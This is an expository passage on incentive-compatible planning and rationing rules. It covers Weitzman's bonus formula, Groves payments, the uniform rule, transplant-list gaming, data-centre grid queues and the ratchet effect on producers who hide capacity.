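Weitzman's rule is a menu in which each target has its own pay schedule. The planner could just as well ask for A's capacity and assign the target that pays best at that capacity. More generally, honest reporting is always a participant's best choice, whatever the others report, exactly when the planner offers a menu that does not depend on the participant's own report and assigns the item on it that is best for the reported type.

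If the planner follows this procedure, an honest participant gets the best item on the menu, and lying can only get it another item from the same menu. Conversely, if honesty is always best under some rule, the outcomes a participant could obtain by changing its report while the others stay fixed form a menu. The participant's report cannot alter this menu, and reporting honestly gets it the best item.

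The nine-tenths rule from the pump factory example fails this test. A factory that reports a capacity of 100 gets a target of 90, but it would earn more with a target of 72, which it could get by reporting 80.

Burkov's fair play principle contains the same idea, and Novikov credits Burkov and A.K. Enaleev with a proof in both directions in 1985. Western economists call their version the taxation principle. In classical Western models, the planner needs to know the probability of each capacity and chooses the rule with the best average result. The Soviet school required only a range of possible capacities and looked for the best result the planner could guarantee. A planner with little past data may find a range easier to supply.

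With a single producer, the planner can replace any planning rule with a fair play rule that is at least as good. Novikov explains that this guarantee weakens with many participants, because each one's best message may depend on what the others are like. Researchers have proved the result for certain kinds of rule, including some for dividing resources, combining expert opinions and setting prices inside a firm. In the general case, a fair play rule can do worse than one that tolerates some lying, and Burkov's school regards the exact relationship between the two as an open question.

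When a planner uses internal prices, a participant's own report can change the menu it is offered. Suppose the planner needs 150 pumps from factories A and B and pays both the same price per pump. Making y pumps costs a factory y²/(2r), where r measures its efficiency and is 100 for A and 50 for B. The planner asks each factory for its efficiency, sets the price at 150 divided by the sum of the reports, and gives each factory a target equal to its reported efficiency times the price. If both are honest, the price is 1, and A makes 100 pumps at a cost of 50, for a profit of 50. If A reports 80 instead, the price rises to 1.15, and A makes 92 pumps for a profit of 64.

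The same lie fails in a large enough group. With 99 other factories like A and an order for 10,000 pumps, a report of 80 leaves A with only 48. Its best lie is to report about 99, which gains it less than 0.01. The Soviet school dealt with lying by assuming that participants ignore their own influence on the price. In the West, John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite showed that the gain from manipulating a market falls towards zero as the number of participants grows. But the Soviet assumption is a poor basis for a planner with only five departments, and in a 2021 survey Burkov and his colleagues called models that rely on it "rather degenerate". Nobody has worked out how quickly the gain from lying falls under the Soviet pricing rules.

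### When the report also decides who gets the steel

Weitzman assumed that each factory's inputs were fixed. In *Soviet Success Indicators and Evaluation of Divisional Management* (1978), Loeb and Magat objected that rewards tied to a division's report fail when divisions compete for a shared input.

Suppose the planner has 20 tonnes of spare steel and gives it to whichever factory reports that it can make more extra pumps from it. Factory A could make 20 and factory B only 14. If both are honest, A gets the steel and B's manager earns nothing from it. If B's manager claims 21, B gets the steel and makes 14 pumps, six fewer than A would have made, but the manager earns 0.4 × 21 − 0.7 × 7 = 3.5 points.

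Raising c does not reliably stop the lie. In this case a deduction of more than 1.2 points per missing pump would be enough. But if A could make only 15 pumps, B's manager would need to claim just 16, and the deduction would have to exceed 3.2. The closer the two factories are in capacity, the larger the deduction has to be. A large deduction also makes every manager name a more cautious target.

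Theodore Groves's solution was to give each manager a stake in everyone's results. Each manager earns 0.4 points for every pump their own factory makes from the steel, and 0.4 for every pump the other factory has reported it will make under the chosen allocation. If B's manager is honest, A gets the steel and B's manager earns 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. Claiming 21 pumps would win B the steel but earn its manager only 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 points. A's manager would also drop from 8 points to 5.6 by letting the steel go to B, so both managers now want it to go where it makes the most pumps.

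This is expensive because the planner pays twice for the same 20 pumps. The planner can pay less by subtracting from each manager's points an amount that the manager's own report cannot change. Edward Clarke's version subtracts the value of what the other factories could have produced if the manager's factory had taken no steel. A's manager then earns 8 − 5.6 = 2.4 points and B's earns 8 − 8 = 0. B's manager still has no reason to lie, because claiming 21 would now bring a loss of 2.4 points.

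Groves payments create financial problems that adjusting the formula can't remove. Novikov notes that the payments generally don't add up to zero, so someone has to cover a deficit or absorb a surplus. Another version balances the budget, but it makes honesty the best choice only on average, given what each participant expects of the others. It also generally can't ensure that everyone is willing to take part. Managers may also resent the method, because A's bonus depends on B's forecast and can fall in a year when A has done nothing differently.

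### What happened when planners used these rules

The Soviet reform of 1965 already paid a higher rate for planned output than for output above the plan. Kushnirsky reports that enterprises responded by setting even lower targets. One reason was that superiors punished managers who missed a target, whatever the formula allowed. In Weitzman's model, this means the true c was much larger than the official one. If missing a target by one pump felt like losing 4 points instead of 0.7, A's manager would accept only a 5% chance of a shortfall and would name 82 pumps instead of 96.

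Kushnirsky's other explanation is that managers made up for the lower rate on extra output by producing more of it, which required a low target. But the formula would have paid them more for the same output if they had included it in the target. The explanation makes more sense if managers also valued a high overfulfilment figure for its own sake. They could also soften the formula's penalties by drawing on about 30 special bonus funds. Kushnirsky gives no figures for how far targets fell, but by the end of the 1960s Gosplan had begun a study of how demanding targets ought to be, which he reads as an admission that the incentives had failed.

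The 1971 scheme made the choice of target explicit. Weitzman mentions reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it after unforeseen events. A manager who expects the planner to waive the deduction in a bad year will name a higher target than the formula predicts.

Soviet enterprises also made counterplans, in which they volunteered for higher targets than the ministry had assigned. Workers at a Leningrad factory proposed the first one in 1930 as part of a campaign of pledges. In the 1970s the government attached bonuses to counterplans.

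The response looked impressive at first, with 14,000 industrial enterprises officially reported to have counterplans in 1974. A large pipe-rolling plant in Chelyabinsk took part eagerly, but it had just rebuilt several workshops and so had room to promise more. In 1976, 35.7% of enterprises in 28 industrial ministries adopted a counterplan for sales, but by 1980 only 9.3% did. For labour productivity, the share fell from 14% to 4.3%. Many counterplans had become a formality, and an enterprise that managed with fewer resources risked getting fewer in the next plan. The figures mix old-fashioned pledges with the new bonuses, so they are weak evidence about the formula itself, but they do show that most enterprises declined to volunteer for a higher target when they could.

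Burkov's own methods also reached industry. He began working with A.A. Ashimov in Alma-Ata, now Almaty, in 1972. In the 1980s their groups designed production schedules for nonferrous metal plants in Kazakhstan, with lead refining as one worked example. The scheduling program considered only plans that would be profitable for the people carrying them out, and the researchers added incentives for truthful data. Novikov cites Burkov's testimony that Kazakh enterprises used the system, but gives no figures for output or the accuracy of reports. The testimony suggests that a plant can run on such a method, but it isn't evidence that reports became more honest.

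### Regulators' menus, and a laboratory test

Weitzman suggested using his rule for government contractors, rewarding low costs instead of high output. Regulators of monopolies face a similar problem, because a company that persuades them its costs will be high gets a larger allowance. A regulator can offer a menu in which a company that forecasts low costs keeps more of any saving and bears more of any overrun. The invented figures below show, in millions of pounds, what the company gains or loses for each combination of forecast and actual cost.

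| Forecast | Share of savings and overruns | Actual cost 90 | Actual cost 100 | Actual cost 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| 100 | 40% | 7.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 110 | 30% | 6 | 3 | 0 |

In every column, the company does best if its forecast was correct. A company that expects costs of 90 gives up 2 million by forecasting 110.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a menu called the Information Quality Incentive for the companies that own the gas and electricity networks. According to Utility Week, in the first round of price controls under Ofgem's RIIO system, companies with good enough business plans won early approval and kept a larger share of any underspending. The others had to resubmit their plans, and Ofgem calculated a benchmark from the new figures and its own cost estimates, giving its own estimates more weight.

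Ofgem dropped this menu for the next round, which started in April 2021 under the rules in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019). *RIIO-ED2 framework decision*, the consultancy Oxera's summary of the plans for local electricity networks, lists both a reward for ambitious, high-quality business plans and sharing rates that depend on confidence in the cost estimates. These replacements suggest that Ofgem decided its own judgement of the costs was a better basis for the sharing rate than the company's forecast. That would be a natural step for a regulator that already gave its own estimates more weight, because a menu adds little if the regulator trusts its own figures more than the company's answers.

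The new system hasn't closed the gap between what companies request and what Ofgem allows. Oxera (2025) reports that Ofgem allowed 85% of the spending companies requested in the latest round, compared with 84% in the round before. Six of eight companies earned a reward for their business plans, but the largest reward was 0.118% of equity, or £1.18 million for a company with £1 billion in equity. A company and its regulator can honestly disagree about what a pipeline should cost, so the 15% that Ofgem disallowed doesn't measure lying. But a company that expects a cut of that size has a reason to inflate its request.

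Laboratory games suggest that people don't always behave as the theory predicts. Novikov describes 19 business games, with 769 rounds in all, in which players divided a limited resource. Each player proposed a complete division and paid a penalty if the proposal differed from the average. The rule had a single equilibrium, which was efficient. Only 8 of the games came close to an efficient division, and they did so because the players cooperated. The researchers had proved that a step-by-step adjustment would lead to the equilibrium, but they never saw players adjust in this way. In later comparisons, none of the rules with payments did better than a simple rule without payments.

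### Choosing the rates: rent, risk and collusion

A designer has to decide how much to pay for honest reports. If b is 0.4, a factory that can make only 80 pumps earns 32 points for a target of 80, while A earns 40 points for a target of 100. The additional 8 points are what the planner pays to learn what A can do. If the planner already knew that A could make at least 95 pumps, it could offer 32 points for a target of 95, and the additional payment would fall to 2 points. The more the planner already knows about capacity, the less it has to pay for honest reports.

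Cutting b also saves money, but if b is too low, the manager will hide capacity. If each pump beyond 80 takes effort worth 0.3 points to A's manager, revealing the full capacity leaves the manager 2 points better off than imitating the weaker factory. If the planner cuts b to 0.25, revealing it leaves the manager 1 point worse off, so the manager will report 80. Enaleev's optimal scheme, as Novikov describes it, pays one reward for fulfilling the plan and a separate one for how demanding the plan is. This separation lets a designer see how much of the budget goes to information rent.

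Cautious managers report less than bold ones with identical factories. Weitzman showed that a risk-averse manager names a target with a smaller chance of failure than the formula gives, and Snowberger (1977) studied this case further. For example, if A's manager minds losing a point in a shortfall twice as much as missing a point in a good period, the acceptable chance of a shortfall drops from 40% to 25%, and the target from 96 to 90. The planner can't tell from the report whether A is a weaker factory or has a more cautious manager. The planner can reduce this gap between cautious and bold managers' reports by cutting all three rates in the same proportion, which leaves the percentile formula unchanged and puts less of the manager's income at risk. But this also gives the manager less reason to work hard.

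Collusion is harder to prevent, because most of these rules assume that participants act alone. Under the Clarke version of Groves payments, B's manager earns nothing whether the report is 14 pumps or none. But if B's manager reports none, the reward for A's manager rises from 2.4 points to 8, and the two can share the difference. More generally, according to Novikov's survey, rules that secure honesty through payments cannot also prevent collusion.

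Managers can exploit Weitzman's rule more simply by moving output between factories. Suppose factory A has one pump more than its target and factory B has one too few. The surplus pump earns A's manager 0.2 points, and the missing one loses B's manager 0.7. If A quietly sends the pump to B, the two managers together gain half a point, and the planner's records show that both factories forecast perfectly. A designer can make this less profitable by bringing the rates a and c closer together, but the gaps between the rates also give each manager a reason to report accurately.

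## Rationing a scarce resource when users can overstate their needs

Groves payments can direct spare steel to the factory that will gain the most from it, but many planners can't charge the people they serve. A hospital network doesn't auction livers, and a university allocating computing time may not want the richest department to get it all. These planners have to divide the resource based on what users say they need.

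### Proportional rationing

Suppose a planner has 100 units of computing time to divide between a large team that needs 80 units and a small team that needs 40. If both teams report their needs honestly, proportional rationing, the equal percentage cut that the pump factories faced over steel, gives the large team 67 units and the small team 33.

The small team can get its full 40 by claiming about 53, which leaves the large team with 60. The large team can get its full 80 only by claiming four times as much as the small team.

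| Who has just changed its claim | Large team claims | Small team claims | Large team gets | Small team gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both honest) | 80 | 40 | 67 | 33 |
| Small team | 80 | 53 | 60 | 40 |
| Large team | 213 | 53 | 80 | 20 |
| Small team | 213 | 142 | 60 | 40 |
| Large team | 569 | 142 | 80 | 20 |

By the last row, the teams are claiming 711 units between them and still need 120. Nothing in the claims tells the planner that.

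The spiral stops if the planner refuses any claim above a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the large team claims 100 and the small team claims 67, so they receive 60 and 40 units. The large team wants more but can't raise its claim, and the small team has what it needs. Novikov describes this as the general pattern for a family of rules that give larger shares for larger claims. In equilibrium, every user left short claims the maximum, and every user who claims less gets exactly what it wants.

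Suppliers see the same inflation when a product runs short. In *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang list rationing as one of four reasons why orders swing more widely than sales. They report that Hewlett-Packard could not tell whether orders for its LaserJet printers came from real customers or from resellers hoping for a bigger allocation. When the company stopped rationing, many resellers cancelled, and the extra stock and capacity cost it millions of dollars.

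Inflating an order is risky if the buyer has to keep what arrives. In *An equilibrium analysis of linear proportional and uniform allocation*, Lariviere and Cachon point out that a retailer who orders too much gets too much whenever there is enough supply to fill every order. Free cancellation removes that risk. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang therefore recommend stricter cancellation terms and dividing scarce stock by past sales instead of current orders. Past sales are harder to fake, but a retailer can still raise them by cutting prices in a slack month to get a larger share of the stock in the next shortage.

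### The uniform rule

Under the uniform rule, everyone gets the smaller of their claim and a common cap, which the planner sets so that the shares add up to the whole supply. For the two teams, the planner starts with an equal split of 50 each. The small team claims only 40, so it gets 40, and the large team gets the remaining 60, which is the cap.

With more users, the planner repeats the step. Suppose four teams claim 10, 20, 50 and 60 units out of 100. An equal split is 25 each, so the first team gets the 10 it claimed. Splitting the remaining 90 among the other three gives 30 each, so the second team gets its 20. The last two teams split the remaining 70 and get 35 each.

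Neither of the original two teams can gain by lying. The small team already has all it wants. The large team gets 60 whether it claims 60, 80 or 8,000, and gets less if it claims less than 60. The rule also passes the menu test for honest reporting, because a team's own claim doesn't change the limit on what it can get. When the small team claims 40, the large team can have any amount up to 60, and when the large team claims 80, the small team can have any amount up to 50.

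*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, a 2024 paper, explains the two-person version in terms of responsibility. Whoever claims more than an equal split bears the shortage. The rule also works in reverse, when people want less than the total that must be assigned. If the teams must cover 150 hours of night shifts but the large team would prefer 80 and the small team 40, the planner sets a floor instead of a cap. The large team works its preferred 80 hours and the small team works 70.

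The teams also ended up with a division of 60 and 40 under proportional rationing with a ceiling on claims. Burkov's school studied such rules, worked out where users' inflated claims would lead, and built a rule that gives the same result from honest claims. They called it the serial mechanism, and Novikov notes that it is the uniform rule under another name, which is why the two divisions match. He dates their proof to a 1989 monograph. The French economist Jean-Pascal Benassy had already described the rule itself as a way of rationing.

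Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that for a single good that can be divided into any amounts, only the uniform rule has these three properties. Honesty is always a user's best choice, whatever the others claim. No other division would make one user better off without hurting another. The planner looks only at the claims, not at who made them.

The planner may also face other limits, such as a maximum gap between any two shares. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, proves that for groups of two to six, much the same three properties still single out one rule, provided the limits treat everyone alike and meet some mathematical conditions. Chen's proof for groups of any size also requires that a user's share can't change while the amount it most wants stays the same.

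People do not always see that honesty is safe, even when a rule gives them no reason to misstate their needs. ZLC, a logistics research centre in Zaragoza, reports laboratory experiments in which participants played retailers ordering scarce stock. They ordered what they needed 45% of the time under the uniform rule, but less than 10% of the time under proportional rationing and under a linear rule that takes the same number of units off every order. They also misstated their needs by less under the uniform rule, and the stock went to better use. But more than half the orders under that rule were still wrong, so a planner should explain the rule and not treat the claims as exact.

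### Where the cap stops working

Sprumont's result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each user has one most-preferred amount and is worse off the further its share is above or below that amount. Computing jobs often break this condition. Suppose the large team could use 80 units for a big training run or 20 for a small one, and has to pay for storage on anything in between. If it honestly claims 80, it gets 60, which is too little for the big run and more than the small one needs, so it does better to claim 20.

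The uniform rule also works only if users don't care what the others get. Cho and Tang (2014) discuss an earlier finding that it can fail when two retailers compete for the same customers. For example, if the small team claims 50 instead of 40, it gets 10 units it doesn't need, but its rival's share drops from 60 to 50. For two firms selling similar products, that reduction may be worth the cost of storing the surplus.

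A team can also beat the cap by registering twice. If the large team presents itself as two teams that need 40 each, the planner gives each of the three equal claims about 33 units, so the large team gets about 67 instead of 60. Splitting a claim doesn't help under proportional rationing, because two claims of 40 count the same as one of 80. A planner who uses a common cap therefore has to know who is behind each claim. It can also give larger teams a higher cap, for example in proportion to their staff, as long as teams can't manipulate the staff count.

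A planner with several goods can set a separate cap for each, as in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025). Users still do best by reporting honestly if getting closer to their ideal amount of one good always helps them, regardless of how much they get of the others. This condition doesn't hold for a user whose program needs processors and memory together.

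Ali Ghodsi and colleagues designed a rule for sharing several resources among users who might overstate their needs in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). For each user, the planner finds the resource they need the largest fraction of, then equalises those fractions across users. In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so memory limits A. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The planner runs three tasks for A and two for B, which gives A two-thirds of the memory and B two-thirds of the processors. If A claims to need 2 processors per task, the planner gives A only enough memory for 2.25 tasks, so A is worse off. The guarantee that users can't gain by overstating their needs depends on them needing resources in fixed proportions.

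The same paper describes what users did under cruder rules. At Yahoo, one user noticed that the slots for the first stage of a standard data-processing job were crowded and moved the work into the second stage, where slots were free. Another search company gave dedicated machines to users who could promise to keep them busy, and people soon added infinite loops to their code. These anecdotes don't show how common the behaviour was, but they show that users can fake their usage as well as their stated needs, which matters for any AI allocator that replaces a request form with a usage log.

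The uniform rule's main drawback is that it ignores how much each unit is worth. Suppose the large team would gain $50 from each of the 20 units it didn't get, while the small team gains only $5 from each of its last 20. Moving those 20 units would create $900 of value, but the claims don't show this. If the planner asked the teams what a unit was worth and gave priority to the highest answer, the small team would say $60. Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere show in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that when a supplier can only divide up its stock, some rules get retailers to order exactly what they need, but none of those rules maximises the retailers' total profit.

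### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Rules that make honesty everyone's best choice are rare, and a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s explains why. It covers rules that use people's rankings to choose one outcome from a finite list of three or more, where people may rank the outcomes in any order and any outcome can win. If honesty is always everyone's best choice under such a rule, the rule must be dictatorial, meaning that the same person's favourite always wins.

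For example, nine departments vote on where to put a shared warehouse. Four want it in the north, three in the centre and two in the south, and the two that want the south prefer the centre to the north. If everyone votes honestly, the north wins with four votes. If the two southern departments vote for the centre instead, the centre wins with five. Changing the voting system can remove this opportunity to gain by voting dishonestly, but the theorem implies that there will be another unless the planner hands the decision to one department.

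The theorem rules out a general-purpose procedure that accepts any preferences and never rewards a lie. It doesn't imply that people will lie often or gain much by it. It also doesn't apply if the planner can rule out some preferences beforehand, which is why the uniform rule can avoid rewarding lies. The same approach works for some shared decisions. Suppose three departments want a server shutdown to start at 1, 2 and 6 a.m. If the planner takes the average, the shutdown starts at 3 a.m., and the third department can move it to 5 a.m. by asking for noon. If the planner takes the middle request instead, the shutdown starts at 2 a.m. and no department can gain by exaggerating.

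Payments are another way to discourage users from overstating their needs, because the planner can safely assume that everyone prefers more money to less. But payments favour users with more money, and inside an organisation they may only move funds from one budget to another.

### Artificial currencies

A planner can avoid that objection by issuing its own money. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 American food banks, did this in 2005. Until then, food banks had waited their turn and taken whatever food was available. In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017), the economist Canice Prendergast describes how the charity gave each food bank an allowance of "shares" to bid for truckloads of food every day. Food banks that served more poor people got more shares. A food bank with plenty of local vegetables could save its shares for pasta or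 cereal.

The currency discourages exaggeration, because a food bank that overbids for pasta today has less to spend tomorrow. Bids still aren't fully truthful, because the winner pays its own bid, which gives every food bank a reason to offer a little less than the food is worth to it. Saved shares also have value only if there will be something worth buying later, so a team whose project ends in December will spend everything it has left in November, whatever its need. The planner still has to decide how many shares each user gets, and a user that can inflate the measure of need that sets its allowance will do so.

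A simpler version limits how often users can claim urgency. If a team makes ten requests a month and may mark only three as urgent, it does best to mark the three that matter most. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) that the loss from such quotas shrinks towards zero as the number of similar, independent decisions grows. But the planner must know roughly how often real emergencies occur, and a team that has seven in one month will have to leave four unmarked.

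### Proof of need in transplant lists

Planners who can't use money or quotas often ask for evidence that is hard to fake. Until early 2002, patients waiting for a liver in the United States moved up the list when they were admitted to intensive care. New rules then ranked most patients by a score based on blood tests. Jason Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), found that transplant centres put fewer waiting patients in intensive care after the change, and that the drop was largest where several centres competed for the same organs. The link with competition suggests that doctors had admitted some patients partly to move them up the list.

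The pattern later recurred in heart allocation. Since October 2018, American patients supported by a balloon pump in the aorta have generally ranked in the second-highest of six priority groups. William Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy*, found that centres began using the pumps more. The rule clearly changed treatment, but some of those patients may have needed a pump anyway, and a doctor who expects a quick transplant has a sound medical reason to choose a temporary device over a permanent one.

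In these cases the records could be accurate because the patient really was in intensive care or on a pump. An auditor would find nothing wrong, and the patient bore part of the burden of proving need. Blood tests are a better basis for priority because doctors have less reason to change treatment to affect them, but a score based on them can still be manipulated. Germany allocated livers by a similar score that gave extra points for dialysis, and in 2012 investigators found that staff at some centres had recorded dialysis that never took place.

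### Queues and deposits for grid connections

Queues ration by making people wait, which tests need only if waiting is a burden. Queuing outside a shop takes up a morning, but a developer may pay very little to hold a place in the queue for an electricity grid connection. In the recent rush to build data centres, some developers have requested connections for projects they may never build.

Requests from large users to connect to the Texas grid rose from about 48 gigawatts in 2023 to more than 474 in 2026, according to the Reuters report *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Across parts of the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South, requests exceeded 700 gigawatts, more than ten times the estimated power use of all American data centres. *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers* (Bambridge,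 2026) reports that Britain's queue of projects seeking to draw power grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts, with at least 80 gigawatts for data centres.

Requests for a scarce resource can exceed real demand even when nobody lies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests and no idea how many are real*, explains that a developer can apply at several sites and build at only one. Each request may describe a real possibility, but adding them up counts the same data centre several times. Position in the queue can also decide who gets connected first, so a company that waits for funding may end up behind a speculative request filed two years earlier.

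Utilities have responded by making developers commit money. Exelon, which owns six American utilities, began signing agreements that require collateral. At ComEd, its Illinois utility, projects of 50 megawatts or more must post collateral for ten years of transmission revenue. *Exelon 'high probability' data center load falls 40%* (Howland, 2026) reports that the agreements cut the demand Exelon considers most likely by 40%. Conduit Street's *Exelon Cuts Data Center Demand Forecast After Stricter Review* (2026) gives the figures for Exelon's wider pipeline. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports a larger drop at Ohio Power after it introduced special terms for large users.

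| Requests counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exelon, "high probability" | 18 GW | 11 GW |
| Exelon, wider pipeline | about 43 GW | 25 GW |
| Ohio Power | more than 30 GW | 13 GW |

These drops don't measure how much of the demand was false. A deposit also drives away developers who have a real project but little cash, and other developers may have moved their requests to a utility that charges less. Only some of the remaining demand is backed by collateral. T&D World's *Exelon weeds out data center pipeline* (2026) puts the collateral at about $1 billion for 4 gigawatts, or $250,000 per megawatt. The other 7 gigawatts were in advanced stages of design.

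Many grid operators also require proof of progress, such as land rights or a permit. BloombergNEF found that these maturity requirements are easy to introduce and put little burden on serious developers, but that there is minimal evidence that strict ones speed up connections. It judged the evidence for financial commitments stronger, but warned that most of the policies are too new to evaluate.

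Whether a deposit deters backup requests depends largely on when the developer gets it back. Suppose a developer plans one 300-megawatt data centre and values a reserved place at a second site at $4 million as a backup. A deposit of $50,000 per megawatt comes to $15 million. If the deposit is always refunded, holding the second place for two years costs only the interest, about $2.4 million at 8% a year, so the developer keeps it. If the developer loses the deposit on any site it doesn't build, it gives up the second place, and the deposit on the site it does build still costs only the interest. A non-refundable fee would also deter the backup request, but the developer would have to pay $15 million for its real project too.

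Texas considered a fee of that size and dropped it. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. As a result, the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its first joint review of the requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT said it might question more than 400 large and medium-sized users and planned to finish the audit by December (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*).

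Before that audit was due, the state's utility commission adopted new connection rules. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers longer to start drawing power. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) puts the fee at $50,000 per megawatt. Developers now pay a flat $100,000 for a connection study, and a project can fall two years behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity. Developers still post financial security, but after such a report the utility deducts what they owe and returns the rest.

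The flat charge is $1,000 per megawatt for a 100-megawatt project and $100 per megawatt for a 1,000-megawatt project. It might discourage a developer from applying at a fifth site, but it gives the developer no reason to request less power at any one site.

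## Working out when a capable producer will hide its capacity

A rule that rewards honest reporting in a single year can still leave an honest producer worse off over several years, because an honest report can lead to harder targets. Whether a capable producer hides its capacity depends on how the bonus it would earn now by reporting honestly compares with the bonuses it would lose later. This comparison is easiest to work out when the planner raises targets by a fixed formula that everyone knows.

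### What a fixed formula leaves of the bonus

Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models a manager who knows how this year's results will affect later targets. In a simple version, the planner pays b for each pump above the target and deducts b for each pump below it. It then adds a fixed share, u, of the surplus to the next year's target. If u is one half and A beats a target of 80 by 10 pumps, the next target is 85.

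Suppose A's manager makes one more pump this year and leaves the plans for later years unchanged. Next year's target rises by u. That narrows the gap between output and target, so the planner's next adjustment is smaller, and the target for the year after is higher by only u(1 − u). In the following year it is higher by u(1 − u)², and so on. Each of these increases costs the manager b times its size. At an interest rate of r, the lost bonuses are worth this much today:

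b × [u/(1 + r) + u(1 − u)/(1 + r)² + u(1 − u)²/(1 + r)³ + …] = b × u/(r + u)

Subtracting this from the b that the manager earns now leaves:

b × r/(r + u)

If the interest rate is 10% and the planner adds half of the surplus to the target each year (u = 1/2), the manager keeps 0.1/0.6, or a sixth, of the bonus. A $100 bonus for an extra pump is worth about $17, because the manager later loses $50, $25, $12.50 and so on, which add up to $100. In effect the bonus is an interest-free loan, and the manager gains only the interest. The gain is larger if repayment is slow. The manager keeps $50 of the $100 when the planner adds only a tenth of the surplus each year, and about $9 when it adds all of it.

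This can greatly reduce output. Suppose the first pump beyond 80 requires effort that A's manager would need $4 to make up for, the second $8, and so on up to $80 for the twentieth. If the true bonus were $100, the manager would make all 100 pumps. At $17, the manager stops at 84. The same calculation applies every year, so A goes on making 84 pumps. The target gradually settles at 84, and the planner sees a factory that reliably meets its plan.

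A planner that is sure of its formula could restore the incentive by paying six times as much per pump. The total bonus would shrink as the target caught up with output. But the manager would also lose $600 for every pump the factory fell short through bad luck, and the incentive would work only if the manager believed that the planner would never change the formula.

### Naming a target this year and living with it next year

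The same reasoning applies to the bonus rule under which managers name their own targets. At the rates used earlier, A's manager loses 0.2 points this year by leaving a pump out of the target and delivering it as a surprise.

But the manager earns 0.4 points for each pump added to the planner's provisional target, and loses those points if the planner has already included the pump in next year's figure. If the manager values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now, hiding and reporting are equally good when:

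0.2 = 0.9 × 0.4 × (share of the pump added to next year's provisional target)

The share is 0.2/0.36, or about 56%. Above that share, the manager does better by leaving the pump out of the target and delivering it as a surprise.

This threshold applies when the higher provisional target lasts one year and the planner looks only at reports. If the higher target is permanent, the threshold falls below 6%. If the planner also looks at deliveries, an unpromised pump raises next year's target as much as a promised one, so the manager can protect next year's bonus only by not making the pump. Suppose making the pump takes effort worth 0.3 points. An honest manager then gains just 0.1 points from it this year, and will stop making it once the planner adds more than 28% of it to next year's target.

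Weitzman noted in 1976 that the Soviet rules fixed the provisional targets and bonus rates for a whole five-year plan. He thought this made the problem much less acute without removing it. When reporting the extra pump in every year of one plan raises the provisional target in every year of the next, a manager facing the same rates will hide it only if the planner adds more than 85% of it to that target. But if the planner bases the next plan on the report from the last year of the current one, the manager can hide the pump for one year and get a lower provisional target for five, so the threshold falls to about 14%. A planner that locks its targets for a fixed term should therefore trust reports from early in the term more than those from the end.

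### A planner that decides afresh each year

But planners rarely bind themselves to a formula. Freixas and colleagues worked out what a producer does when it knows the planner will set each year's terms to suit itself best. Their model has two years and two possible kinds of factory, capable and weak.

Each further pump takes more effort than the last, but neither kind of factory has a fixed limit on output. Making y pumps takes effort worth ky²/(2θ), where k is a constant and θ is the factory's productivity, which is H for a capable factory and L for a weak one. A factory offered a bonus of b per pump keeps producing until the effort of making one more would be worth b, so it makes bθ/k pumps.

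Paying out money also has a cost for the planner, such as the damage done by the taxes that raise it. The shadow price of output, s, is the value of a pump divided by the cost of paying out a dollar. If a pump is worth $125 and each dollar paid out costs $1.25, the shadow price is $100. A planner that knew the factory's productivity would set the bonus at the shadow price.

Suppose k is 2, H is 2 and L is 1. The planner pays a bonus of $100 for each pump above a quota of 25. At that bonus, a capable factory makes 100 pumps and a weak one makes 50. The weak factory earns $2,500, which just covers its effort. The capable one earns $7,500 for effort worth $5,000, so it has an information rent of $2,500.

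If the capable factory makes 100 pumps, the planner recognises that it is capable and raises the quota to 50 for the second year. The bonus then just covers the effort, so the factory earns no rent. If it makes 50 pumps, the planner takes it for a weak factory and leaves the quota unchanged.

| What the capable factory makes in year 1 | Surplus in year 1 | Surplus in year 2 | Total, with year 2 counted at 0.9 |
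|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pumps | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| 50 pumps | $1,250 | $2,500 | $3,500 |

The factory hides. The planner can make hiding more expensive by offering a higher bonus in the first year, because a factory that holds back output then gives up more money. With this cost function, a capable factory that copies a weak one loses b²(H − L)²/(2kH) in the first year. If the planner is convinced, the factory gains s²(H − L)/(2k) in the second, which it multiplies by its discount factor, d. Every capable factory reveals itself only if the loss is at least as large as the discounted gain, which means:

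b ≥ s × √(dH/(H − L))

In the example the square root is 1.34, so the first-year bonus has to be at least $134.

### Pooling, separating and the range between

At a lower bonus, some or all of the capable factories hide. If half of all factories are weak, the example has these outcomes:

| First-year bonus | What capable factories do | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $126 | All copy the weak ones (pooling) | Nothing |
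| Between $126 and $134 | Some copy, some reveal themselves (mixed) | Which factories are capable, in some cases |
| $134 or more | All reveal themselves (separating) | The productivity of every factory |

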